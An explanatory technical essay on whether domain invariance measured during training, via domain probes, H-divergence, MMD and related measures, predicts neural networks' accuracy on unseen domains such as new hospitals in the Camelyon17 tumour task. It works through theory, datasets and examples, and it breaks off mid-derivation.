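# Does Domain Invariance Measured During Training Predict Out-of-Distribution Generalization?

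## What the question asks

Neural networks that read medical images often lose accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. Tumour detection is a standard example. Researchers take microscope slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at three hospitals, cut the slides into small square patches, and train a network to recognise which patches contain tumour. They then test the network on patches from a fourth hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for such changes between training and use, includes this task as one of its ten datasets, called Camelyon17.

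The drop in accuracy can be large. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that one standard network classified 96.6% of patches correctly on held-out data from the three training hospitals, but only 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at another. About half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Differences in staining probably explain part of the trouble. Laboratories stain their slides differently, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on similar data that points to staining as the main source of variation between hospitals. If the network's internal description of a patch carried no trace of the stain, or of anything else that distinguishes one hospital from another, the network might do as well at the fourth hospital as at the first three. Researchers call such a description domain-invariant. Data from the fourth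 hospital isn't available yet, but researchers can measure how close a network comes to domain invariance during training by comparing its descriptions of patches from the three training hospitals. The question is whether that measurement helps predict the network's error at the fourth.

A *domain* is one source of data, such as one hospital. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x (the patches) and labels y (tumour or no tumour), so two domains can differ in how the images look, how common each label is, or how images relate to labels. In *domain generalization*, the learner trains on labelled data from several domains and is tested on domains it has seen no data from. *Domain adaptation* is easier because some data from the target domain, usually unlabelled, are available during training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz,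 2020) points out that domain generalization requires assuming that something stays the same between training and test domains, and methods are built on different assumptions about what that is. The baseline for the other methods is *ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average error over all the training data and ignores domain labels.

Most work on invariance treats a network as a feature extractor h, which turns an input x into a vector z = h(x) called the *representation*, followed by a classifier f, which turns z into a predicted label. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual practice of taking z from the last hidden layer, so f is a single linear layer. Invariance is a property of z, but test-domain error also depends on f.

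### Three notions of invariance

*Marginal domain invariance* holds when the distribution of representations, p(z), is the same in every domain. If the domains are hospitals, for example, nobody could tell from the representations alone which hospital they came from. Researchers usually test for this by training a domain classifier to predict the domain from z. The more its accuracy exceeds chance, the higher the *domain distinguishability* and the lower the invariance.

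*Class-conditional domain invariance* holds when p(z | y) is the same in every domain. For example, tumour patches from all hospitals share one distribution of representations, and healthy patches share another. The overall distribution of representations may still differ between hospitals if tumours are more common at one of them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a third notion of invariance, in which the same classifier on top of the representation must be optimal in every domain. With the usual loss functions and two classes, this means that a given representation z must imply the same probability of tumour in every domain where it occurs, though it may occur more often in some domains than in others.

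These are three different ideas, and one can hold without the others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a toy problem small enough to check by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has two bits, "shape" and "colour". Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with it 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other.

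If the representation keeps the colour and drops the shape, marginal invariance is perfect, because each colour covers half the examples in both domains. The other two kinds of invariance do not hold, because the link between colour and label differs between the domains.

If the representation keeps only the shape, and the label is +1 in 50% of examples in one domain and 90% in the other, class-conditional invariance holds but the other two kinds fail. In the second domain the best guess is +1 whatever the shape, but in the first that guess is right only half the time.

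The remaining case also keeps the shape, but the shape bit is +1 in 50% of examples in one domain and 90% in the other. Each shape implies the same label probabilities as before, so one classifier works for both domains, but both kinds of distribution matching fail.

| Representation, and what differs between the two domains | p(z = +1) | p(z = +1 given y = +1) | p(y = +1 given z = +1) | Notion that holds |
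|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour; its agreement with the label | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.80 | Marginal |
| Shape; how common the label +1 is | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.96 | Class-conditional |
| Shape; how common the shape +1 is | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.96 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Same optimal classifier |

The colour case is worrying because an invariant representation can still fail in a new domain. Kamath and colleagues add a test domain in which colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a network that classifies by colour is wrong on 90% of the test examples. Each colour still covers half the examples there, so the colour representation is marginally invariant across all three domains, including the test domain.

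How far the notions diverge in practice depends a good deal on label shift, meaning a difference between domains in how common each class is. Without label shift, class-conditional invariance brings the other two along with it, by Bayes' rule. With label shift, marginal and class-conditional invariance get in each other's way. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, work this out for groups of patients, and the algebra is the same for hospitals. If a share π of patches contains tumour, then

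p(z) = π · p(z | tumour) + (1 − π) · p(z | healthy).

If the two distributions on the right are the same at every hospital but π is not, p(z) must also differ, because a useful representation keeps the two classes apart. Camelyon17 avoids this conflict because its classes are balanced, but many real datasets are not balanced.

Wang and Veitch (2022) argue in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the right notion of invariance depends on how the data are generated. Their running example is a network that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at clinics with different lighting and cameras. The disease affects the image, so class-conditional invariance fits. They warn that enforcing the wrong notion can make a representation depend more on factors such as lighting. Tumour slides seem similar to the retina case, since the tumour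 affects the tissue in the picture. Even so, much of the work on invariance measures or enforces marginal invariance.

### What "predict" can mean

There are at least three questions here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One version of the question is whether domain distinguishability and test-domain error fall together during a single training run, as measured at successive *checkpoints* (copies of the network saved periodically). The answer matters to someone deciding when to stop training.

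Another version of the question is whether, among networks that differ in architecture, random seed or training method, the more invariant ones have lower test-domain error. This matters to someone who has ten candidate networks and can deploy only one.

Another question is whether an intervention, adding a penalty that pushes the representations of different domains together, lowers test-domain error compared with ordinary training. This question is about cause, whereas the questions about runs and collections are only about correlation.

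A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose that during training, network A's distinguishability falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and its error from 0.40 to 0.20, while network B's distinguishability falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and its error from 0.50 to 0.30. Within each run, the two quantities fall together. But at the end of training, B is much more invariant than A and has a higher error, so anyone who chose the more invariant network would choose the worse one.

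Even if measured invariance ranked networks well by out-of-distribution accuracy, that would not show that forcing invariance helps. Better pretraining, for example, might make networks both more invariant and more accurate. A penalty on domain information could then make domains harder to distinguish without reducing out-of-distribution error.

Forcing invariance can also improve generalization where measured invariance does not correlate with it. Galstyan and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with a penalty on statistical dependence between representation and domain. At a suitable strength, the penalty reduced the error on unseen colours to 0.09, while most other methods and settings left it above 0.8. But across the checkpoints they saved with this penalty, over the full range of strengths, the correlation between distinguishability and error on an unseen domain was only 0.05.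 They attribute this to the strongest penalties, which made the representations invariant by collapsing them so far that the network could not classify even its training data.

Published correlations often mix the questions, too. Galstyan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 using a different penalty on the same digits, but they pooled checkpoints from different moments of training with networks from different penalty strengths. The correlation therefore combines changes within runs with differences between networks, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

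### The datasets

Five datasets come up again and again:

- Camelyon17 is the tumour task. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) counts 302,436 training patches, cut from only 30 slides at three hospitals, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at another.
- Rotated MNIST takes the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection and turns them by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with one domain per angle.
- PACS has 9,991 images of seven classes (dogs, guitars, houses and so on) in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The count comes from *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022).
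- VLCS has 10,729 images of five classes from four existing image collections, by the count in the same paper.
- Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST digits, with a link between colour and label that changes from domain to domain.

Several quite different datasets are called Colored MNIST. In the original, by Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Every digit is red or green, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. This is the toy problem above with real digits in place of the shape bit. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain.

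*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020) uses only the digits 5, 6 and 9 and twelve fixed "colours", each a vector of 50 numbers. The 2021 paper on failure modes reworks this into five domains, each with its own three random colours, one per digit. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds three more variants of the red and green version. Experiments can also differ when the images are the same. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that DomainBed, the widely used test suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, runs Colored MNIST under completely different settings from the original.

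This matters especially for invariance. In the red and green version, both colours are equally common in every domain, so colour alone doesn't help a domain classifier tell the domains apart, and a penalty for marginal invariance doesn't push the model to remove it. In the version with new colours for each domain, colour identifies the domain, so the same penalty directly discourages the model from encoding it. Success on one version is therefore weak evidence about the other.

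### Where people stand

One view is that invariance leads to generalization, because if representations look the same in every domain, a classifier that works on the training domains should also work on new ones. A well-known bound on target-domain error gives this view some support. Galstyan and colleagues take a second view, concluding from their experiments that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for low error on unseen domains. A third view is that other internal properties of a network predict generalization better than invariance does. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several candidates alongside invariance, including flatness, which is how little the loss rises after a small change to the network's weights.

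## How domain distinguishability is measured, and where the measure misleads

To measure marginal invariance with a domain classifier, also called a probe, Galstyan and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run images from every domain through it and store each representation z with the number of the domain it came from.
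3. Train the domain classifier on part of the stored data. Galstyan and colleagues use logistic regression, a linear method.
4. Compute its accuracy on the rest.
5. Subtract the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/K for K equally represented domains.

Suppose there are three hospitals and the probe identifies the right one for 45% of held-out patches. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so the score is 0.45 − 0.333 = 0.117. A perfect probe would score 0.667, so this network's representations contain only a little information about the hospital. The procedure is fast enough to repeat at many checkpoints. It took Galstyan and colleagues about 20 minutes per network on Camelyon17 and less than a minute on coloured digits.

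### Three scores

Galstyan and colleagues define three versions of the score, which differ in the domains they compare and in whether they hold the class fixed. Let n₁ be the number of training domains, and let Pᵢ[g(z) = i] be the share of examples from domain i that a domain classifier g assigns to the right domain. Distinguishability among the training domains is

d0′ = max over g of (1/n₁) Σᵢ Pᵢ[g(z) = i] − 1/n₁.

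The score d1′ has the same form but covers the unseen domains as well. With N domains in total,

d1′ = max over g of (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ[g(z) = i] − 1/N.

For d2′, they train a separate domain classifier within each of the C classes and average the results:

d2′ = (1/C) Σ_y [max over g of (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ[g(z) = i | y]] − 1/N.

Researchers who are still training a network and have no data from the unseen domains can compute only d0′. Computing d1′ requires images from those domains, and d2′ also requires their labels. Researchers can use d1′ and d2′ to find out afterwards why a network failed, but a practical forecast has to use d0′ or a similar measure.

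The toy problem with coloured shapes shows why d2′ is needed. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. A probe given only the colour cannot identify the domain better than chance, so d0′ and d1′ are both zero. Within the class +1, however, a probe can predict the first training domain when the colour is +1 and the test domain when it is −1. These predictions are correct for 90% of the examples in each of those two domains and for none in the second training domain, an average of 60%. The same accuracy is possible in the other class, so subtracting the chance accuracy gives d2′ = 0.60 − 0.333 = 0.267.

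Galstyan and colleagues prove that d2′ is never smaller than d1′ when all classes are equally common in every domain, because the separate probes could always be set equal to the shared one. No such rule connects d0′ and d1′, because they involve different sets of domains. With three training domains and one unseen domain, chance accuracy is 1/3 for d0′ and 1/4 for d1′. To make the two comparable, Galstyan and colleagues drop a training domain whenever they add an unseen one, so that the probe always chooses among the same number of domains.

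They also draw the domain classifier from the same family as the label classifier, so their probe is linear. They reason that domain information should not count if the label classifier cannot decode it.

To see why this is sensible, suppose a linear label classifier marks 95% of tumour patches as tumour at one hospital and only 75% at another. Its output could then be used to guess which hospital a tumour patch came from, with "tumour" meaning the first and "healthy" the second. These guesses would be right for 95% of patches from the first hospital and 25% from the second, or 60% on average. The best linear probe must do at least as well. So if no linear probe can beat chance within either class, then for each class, a linear label classifier must have the same error rate at both hospitals.

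### H-divergence

The theory of domain adaptation has an older measure of the same kind. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the H-divergence between two distributions D and D′ using a family H of classifiers that output 0 or 1:

d_H(D, D′) = 2 · max over h in H of |P_D[h(z) = 1] − P_D′[h(z) = 1]|.

In words, look for the classifier whose rate of 1s differs most between the two domains, and double the difference. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the best classifier may not exist.)

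*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives two objections to using the more obvious L1 distance, which takes the largest difference over all sets of inputs rather than only those that some classifier in H can pick out. The L1 distance cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and error bounds built on it are very loose because it has no connection to the classifiers in use.

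The divergence therefore depends heavily on the choice of H. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the divergence is zero for every pair of domains if H contains only the two constant classifiers, and zero only for identical distributions if H contains every measurable classifier.

Researchers estimate the H-divergence by training a domain classifier. They label the examples from one domain 0 and those from the other 1, then look for the classifier in H with the lowest error, ε. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the divergence between the two samples is 2(1 − 2ε) if the samples are the same size and H contains the reverse of each of its classifiers. Finding the lowest error exactly is computationally intractable for most families of classifiers, so researchers use a classifier that an ordinary learning algorithm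 can find. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train either a linear support vector machine or a deeper network on one part of the data and use its error on the other part as ε. The resulting value of 2(1 − 2ε) is called the "proxy A-distance".

Papers' definitions of the measure differ by a factor of two. Zhao and colleagues leave out the 2 because a constant doesn't affect their argument, but it matters when comparing numbers across papers. The table shows the value that the same domain classifier gives on each scale for two domains of equal size.

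| Error of the domain classifier | Score of Galstyan and colleagues | H-divergence without the 2 | H-divergence with the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0 (perfect) | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |

So a reported divergence of 0.40 could mean an error of 0.40 or 0.30. Some error bounds use a related measure, the HΔH-divergence, which replaces H with the set of possible disagreements between two classifiers from H. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) found that estimates of the HΔH-divergence were noisier than estimates of the plain H-divergence.

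### Distances that need no classifier

One can also compare the distributions directly, most simply by computing the mean and covariance matrix of the representations in each domain and measuring how much these differ between domains. DeepCORAL, one of the methods that Galstyan and colleagues test, penalizes this difference during training.

Means and covariances can miss large differences between domains. Suppose a single feature equals +1 or −1 with equal probability in one domain and follows a standard normal distribution in the other. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance is zero. But the feature is at least 1 in half the examples from the first domain and in only 16% of those from the second, so a probe with a single threshold just below 1 identifies the domain 67% of the time.

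Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can pick up such differences. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two representations are. A common choice is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. If z₁ and z₁′ are independent draws from the first domain, and z₂ and z₂′ from the second, then

MMD² = E[k(z₁, z₁′)] + E[k(z₂, z₂′)] − 2 E[k(z₁, z₂)].

The result is large when examples resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble examples from the other domain. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

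The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) treats the domain as a variable and measures how strongly the representation depends on it, for any number of domains. With two domains and the usual kernel on domain labels, it equals the squared MMD times a constant. HSIC is the penalty that worked well on Galstyan and colleagues' coloured digits when applied at the right strength.

All of these distances are convenient training penalties because they don't require a second classifier that has to keep up with the network. They are harder to interpret as measurements. An MMD of 0.03 means little without the kernel and its width. Feature scale also matters, because halving every feature divides each entry of the covariance difference by four, even though a linear classifier could still separate the domains exactly as well.

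### Weak probes and collapsed representations

A low score may only mean that the probe was too weak. Suppose a representation has two features, with examples from domain A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), examples from domain B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and each point equally common within its domain. Logistic regression sets every weight to zero because both domains have the same mean, so its accuracy is 50%. A straight line that separates (1, −1) from the other three points, with only that point assigned to B, classifies 75% of examples correctly. A small network with a hidden layer classifies all of them correctly. The same representation therefore scores 0, 0.25 or 0.50, depending on the probe.

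The gap between 0.25 and 0.50 comes from the family of classifiers, and whether it matters depends on the purpose. The linear score is the relevant one if a linear layer makes the predictions, but the stronger probe's result refutes any claim that the representation holds no trace of the domain. The gap between 0 and 0.25 is an error for either purpose, because it comes from failing to find the best linear classifier.

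Galstyan and colleagues warn that a fitted classifier can fall short of the optimum, and this happened in their own work. They used logistic regression to estimate the lowest label error that any linear classifier could reach on fixed Camelyon17 representations. The estimate for one hospital was 0.123, but an ordinarily trained linear classifier reached 0.097 on the same representations. Fitted domain classifiers can also fall short of the optimum, which makes the network look more invariant than it is.

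Distance measures also mislead when representations collapse. Zhao and colleagues consider a network that maps every input to the same vector. The two domains then have identical distributions of representations, so H-divergence, MMD and every other distance between distributions are zero. The network is perfectly invariant but useless for prediction, because it cannot tell any inputs apart.

Something close to this happens in practice. The collapse that Galstyan and colleagues saw on coloured digits under strong penalties also occurred on Camelyon17, where most representations clustered around a single point. Checking the training error alongside the invariance score reveals a collapse this severe, but it helps less when the network has lost only some of its information, because what remains may be enough to fit the training domains.

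### The choice of layer

Most studies probe the last hidden layer, and an early diagnostic study shows how much that choice matters. In *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, Piratla and Shankar (2020) examined image classifiers trained with AugMix, a method that blends training images with distorted copies of themselves. They treated clean images as one domain and augmented images as another. They reasoned that if AugMix made a network rely on features common to both domains, a probe should be poor at telling them apart.

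For five combinations of dataset and architecture, a linear probe was trained on 40,000 examples, half clean and half augmented, to tell the two kinds apart. At the last hidden layer, its accuracy on new examples was between 50.2% and 54.5%, barely better than guessing. One layer earlier, it was between 76.8% and 100%. On the two-domain scale of Galstyan and colleagues, the score is at most 0.045 at the last hidden layer and at least 0.268 one layer earlier.

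Piratla and Shankar conclude that the networks share little of their processing between clean and augmented images. That may go too far, because a probe can show that a layer contains information but not that later layers use it. These networks removed most of the linearly readable trace of augmentation before the final classifier. It is unclear whether this last step would also remove the trace of a distortion that was absent from training.

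Piratla and Shankar ran a second test that bears on whether the domains share an optimal classifier. They fitted one label classifier to clean representations from the last hidden layer and another to augmented ones, then split the two classifiers into a common part and a part that varied between them. The varying part was 0.2 to 0.6 times as large as the common part, even though the probe could hardly distinguish the domains at that layer. It is unclear how much this matters for accuracy. When they removed the varying part from the trained networks, error on corrupted images increased.

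### Sample size

With too little data, the score can be too high or too low. A linear classifier on 1,024 features can fit any assignment of domains to 1,025 points, unless the points are specially arranged. A probe scored on a training set that small would therefore perfectly separate two random halves of the same hospital's data. Scoring on held-out examples fixes this problem, but an overfitted probe will do worse on them than the best probe would, making the network look more invariant than it is. Even with 40,000 training examples, one of Piratla and Shankar's probes was 91.8% accurate on those examples but only 85.5% accurate on new ones.

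General guarantees are little help at this scale. Ben-David and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true H-divergence exceeds the divergence between two samples of size m by at most

4 √[(d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family H is. It equals 1,025 for linear classifiers on 1,024 features. With 40,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.15, on a scale that ends at 2.

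The noise in a held-out score is much smaller and easy to calculate. In the example with three hospitals, an accuracy of 0.45 on 400 held-out patches has a standard error of about 0.025, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.17 rather than the measured 0.117, which is enough to reverse the order of two networks with similar scores. The standard error also assumes that the patches are independent, which is doubtful for Camelyon17 because its training patches come from 30 slides. If patches from one slide appear in both the probe's training data and the held-out data, the probe can learn to recognise slides, and its accuracy will overstate how well it could identify the hospital from a new slide.

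### Class composition

Suppose now that the three hospitals differ in how common tumours are: 30% of patches at the first, 50% at the second and 65% at the third. Suppose also that the representation records only whether a patch contains tumour. Within each class, the representation is then the same at all three hospitals, so d2′ is zero. A probe can still predict the third hospital for every tumour patch and the first for every healthy one. It is correct for 70% of patches at the first hospital, none at the second and 65% at the third, an average accuracy of 45%.

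The accuracy and the score of 0.117 are the same as before. Here the score shows only that some hospitals have a larger share of tumour patches, whereas with balanced classes it would show that the network represents patches of the same class differently across hospitals. If the shares were 20%, 50% and 80%, the score would rise to 0.20 with no change in the network. Galstyan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming no label shift, which holds for Camelyon17.

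When classes are not balanced across domains, researchers can train the probes within each class. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this on FMoW, a collection of satellite images showing 62 types of land use. The domains are the years the images were taken, and the mix of land uses varies from year to year. The paper's method, LADDER, learns a "style" representation of each image, meant to capture the year, and a "causal" representation, meant to capture the land use. A training penalty discourages the causal representation from encoding the year.

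A newly trained linear probe on held-out images from the training years identified the year 63.6% of the time from the style representation and 56.2% of the time from the causal one. The penalty had not made the causal representation invariant, perhaps because its effect on the network was scaled down by a factor of more than a thousand. But a linear probe also identified the type of land use from either representation about 96% of the time, so some of the accuracy on the year may have come from differences between years in the mix of land-use types.

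Jiang and colleagues then trained separate probes for each of the roughly 47 classes that had at least 20 sampled images in each of at least three years. Always guessing the most common year would have been right 18.8% of the time. The probes reached 56.8% on the style representation and 41.3% on the causal one. Both representations therefore contain information about the year that the mix of classes cannot explain.

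Holding the class fixed widened the gap between the two representations from about 7 points to 15.5, but sample size may explain part of the increase. The probes used at most 4,096 images from each of eleven years, which leaves fewer than a thousand images per qualifying class on average. The causal representation has 512 features and the style representation 128, so overfitting probably hurt the probes on the causal representation more.

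## The case that invariance should help

The main theoretical argument for invariance comes from domain adaptation. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a classifier's error in a target domain is at most the sum of its error in the source domain, a term for how much the two domains differ, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both. If that combined error is small, a classifier that does well in the source domain using features that look the same in both domains must do well in the target domain.

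### The bound

Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the errors of a classifier h in the source and target domains. For every h in a family H of two-class classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here λ is the *joint optimal error*, the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single classifier in H can reach, and h* is the classifier that reaches it. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well in both domains, so training on the source is unlikely to produce a good target classifier.

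The *HΔH-divergence* is an H-divergence for a different family of classifiers. Take any two classifiers h and h′ from H and build a new one that outputs 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree. HΔH is the set of all classifiers of this kind, so

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P_S[h ≠ h′] − P_T[h ≠ h′]|.

Half the divergence is therefore the most that the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from one domain to the other.

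The proof uses only this and the triangle inequality. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source patches, h* is wrong on 2% of source patches and 4% of target patches (so λ = 0.06), and half the divergence is 0.10.

1. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% + 2% = 7% of patches.
2. Their rate of disagreement changes by at most 10 points between domains, so they disagree on at most 17% of target patches.
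3. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, which is at most 4% + 17% = 21% of patches.

This matches the formula, since 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.21. A feature extractor that reduced the divergence to zero without changing the other terms would lower the guarantee to 11%.

A linear probe can badly understate the divergence in this bound. In the earlier example, domain A lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and domain B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The best linear domain classifier is right 75% of the time, which gives an H-divergence of 1. But two linear label classifiers, one using only the sign of the first feature and the other only the sign of the second, always agree in A and always disagree in B, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, the maximum.

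Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence with a trained linear domain classifier, and acknowledge that this gives a lower bound where the theory needs an upper one. They applied the estimate to Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target domain and other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, so the bound was useless for predicting the actual error. But more distant sources did give higher error on clothing reviews. Ben-David and colleagues assumed λ was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product. The result is evidence that distance between domains matters, but it compares pairs of domains under one fixed set of word-count features, rather than different networks trained on the same domains.

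### From the bound to a training objective

Nobody can change how far apart two hospitals' slides are, but a feature extractor can change how far apart their representations are. The bound applies to representations too, as Zhao and colleagues spell out, provided all its terms refer to classifiers on top of z. This suggests training a network to minimize

source error + β · (difference between the domains' representations),

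where β sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers call this weight λ, which has nothing to do with the joint optimal error.) DeepCORAL's penalty has this form, and so does one based on MMD.

The objective leaves out the joint optimal error because estimating it requires target labels. Researchers usually assume this error is small. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, state this assumption openly and warn that changing the representation can raise the error. The main counterexamples to invariance rely on this possibility.

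Domain-adversarial training, the method of Ganin and colleagues, gets its penalty from a domain classifier that learns alongside the network. Each training step on images goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images, half of them labelled source images and half unlabelled target images, and compute their representations.
2. Let the label classifier predict the classes of the source images, and compute its loss, L_y.
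3. Let the domain classifier predict the domain of every image, and compute its loss, L_d.
4. Update each classifier to lower its own loss.
5. Update the feature extractor to lower L_y and *raise* L_d.

For a weight θ in the feature extractor and a learning rate μ, the update in step 5 is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − β ∂L_d/∂θ).

Suppose the two derivatives are 0.3 and 0.5, and β is 1. The bracket is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so θ increases. The label loss alone would have decreased θ, but increasing θ makes the domains harder to tell apart, and that effect is larger here.

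In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier implements the minus sign. It leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −β in the backward pass, so standard software can train the network. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had already proposed this layer. Ganin and colleagues also raised β gradually, because the domain classifier's gradients are noisy early in training. Their formula gives a β of 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

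The results in domain adaptation were impressive for their time. The table gives accuracy in the target domain, in per cent.

| Source and target | Trained on source only | Domain-adversarial | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits; the same digits blended with photographs | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic house numbers; real ones (SVHN) | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Real house numbers; MNIST digits | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
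| Synthetic traffic signs; real ones | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

The method failed to transfer from MNIST to house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. On Amazon reviews, it clearly reduced the proxy A-distance, but its average accuracy over twelve product pairs was only about 0.2 points higher than an ordinary network's.

One result on the reviews suggests that distance alone is not enough to judge a representation. A method that learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs increased the proxy A-distance compared with the raw data, yet it improved transfer. The bound is a sum, so features that lower the source error or λ enough can offset a larger divergence. The result therefore need not contradict the theory, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to.

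### Standing in for the unseen domain

All these experiments used unlabelled target images during training. In domain generalization no target images are available, so researchers train the domain classifier to tell the training domains from one another. Sicilia and colleagues point out that the original justification then no longer applies, because the bound contains the divergence between source and target but no divergences among the sources. We must also assume that invariance among the training domains can stand in for invariance between them and the unseen one.

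Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, defend this premise for unseen domains that resemble mixtures of the training domains, such as a new hospital whose patches look as if 30% came from the first training hospital, 50% from the second and 20% from the third. They prove that the divergence between any two mixtures is at most the largest divergence between two training domains. This holds because, for any given classifier, the gap between two mixtures is a weighted average of gaps between training domains.

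From this they derive a bound for an unseen domain U. In the version of Sicilia and colleagues, it reads

ε_U(h) ≤ Σᵢ φᵢ εᵢ(h) + λ_φ + ½ γ + ½ δ.

The φᵢ are any fixed weights that add up to 1, and λ_φ is the weighted average of the joint optimal errors of U with each training domain. The term γ is the HΔH-divergence from U to the nearest mixture, and δ is the largest HΔH-divergence between two training domains. This bound follows from applying Ben-David and colleagues' bound to each training domain and taking the weighted average. The divergence from the nearest mixture to any training domain is at most δ, so the divergence from U to that domain is at most γ + δ.

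Suppose the error is 0.04 at each training hospital, λ_φ is 0.06, γ is 0.30 and δ is 0.20. The guarantee is 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.35. Removing every difference between the training hospitals lowers it to 0.25.

But δ matters less than it seems. If the new hospital is a 30/50/20 mixture of the training hospitals, labels included, then the error there is exactly 0.3ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.2ε₃, however different the training hospitals are. Albuquerque and colleagues' bound for this case adds δ to the weighted average, but the extra term is unnecessary. It is also unnecessary when the new hospital is only close to a mixture, because treating the nearest mixture as a single source domain gives a bound with the weighted training error, ½γ and the joint optimal error for that mixture, but no δ. Nobody knows the weights in advance, but the weighted error can't exceed the highest error at any training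 hospital.

In this theory, making the training domains alike helps only if it also brings the unseen domain closer to them. Albuquerque and colleagues argue that it should, because a network can make the training domains indistinguishable only by filtering out domain cues, and it will apply the same filter to images from new domains. They tested this on PACS by holding out each of the four styles in turn and training classifiers to identify the domain from the network's representations. Their adversarial method reduced the estimated divergence between the held-out style and the training styles in most cases, compared with ordinary training.

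That is encouraging, but it doesn't always happen. On Galstyan and colleagues' coloured digits, most methods made the training domains indistinguishable from one another, but the unseen domain remained distinguishable from them. Researchers still use the mixture bound. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) presents it as a motivation for learning invariant representations, and *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) builds on it.

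### What exact invariance would guarantee

Galstyan and colleagues prove two propositions for the ideal case, in which invariance covers the training and test domains together.

One proposition is that marginal invariance implies class-conditional invariance if a common classifier exists that makes no errors. To see why, suppose a classifier f* on top of the representation is right about every patch at every hospital. The tumour patches at each hospital are then exactly the patches whose representations fall in the region where f* outputs "tumour". In symbols,

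p(z | y) = p(z) p(y | z) / ∫ p(z′) p(y | z′) dz′,

where p(y | z) is 1 if f*(z) = y and 0 otherwise. Marginal invariance makes p(z) the same everywhere, and f* makes p(y | z) the same everywhere, so p(z | y) must be the same too.

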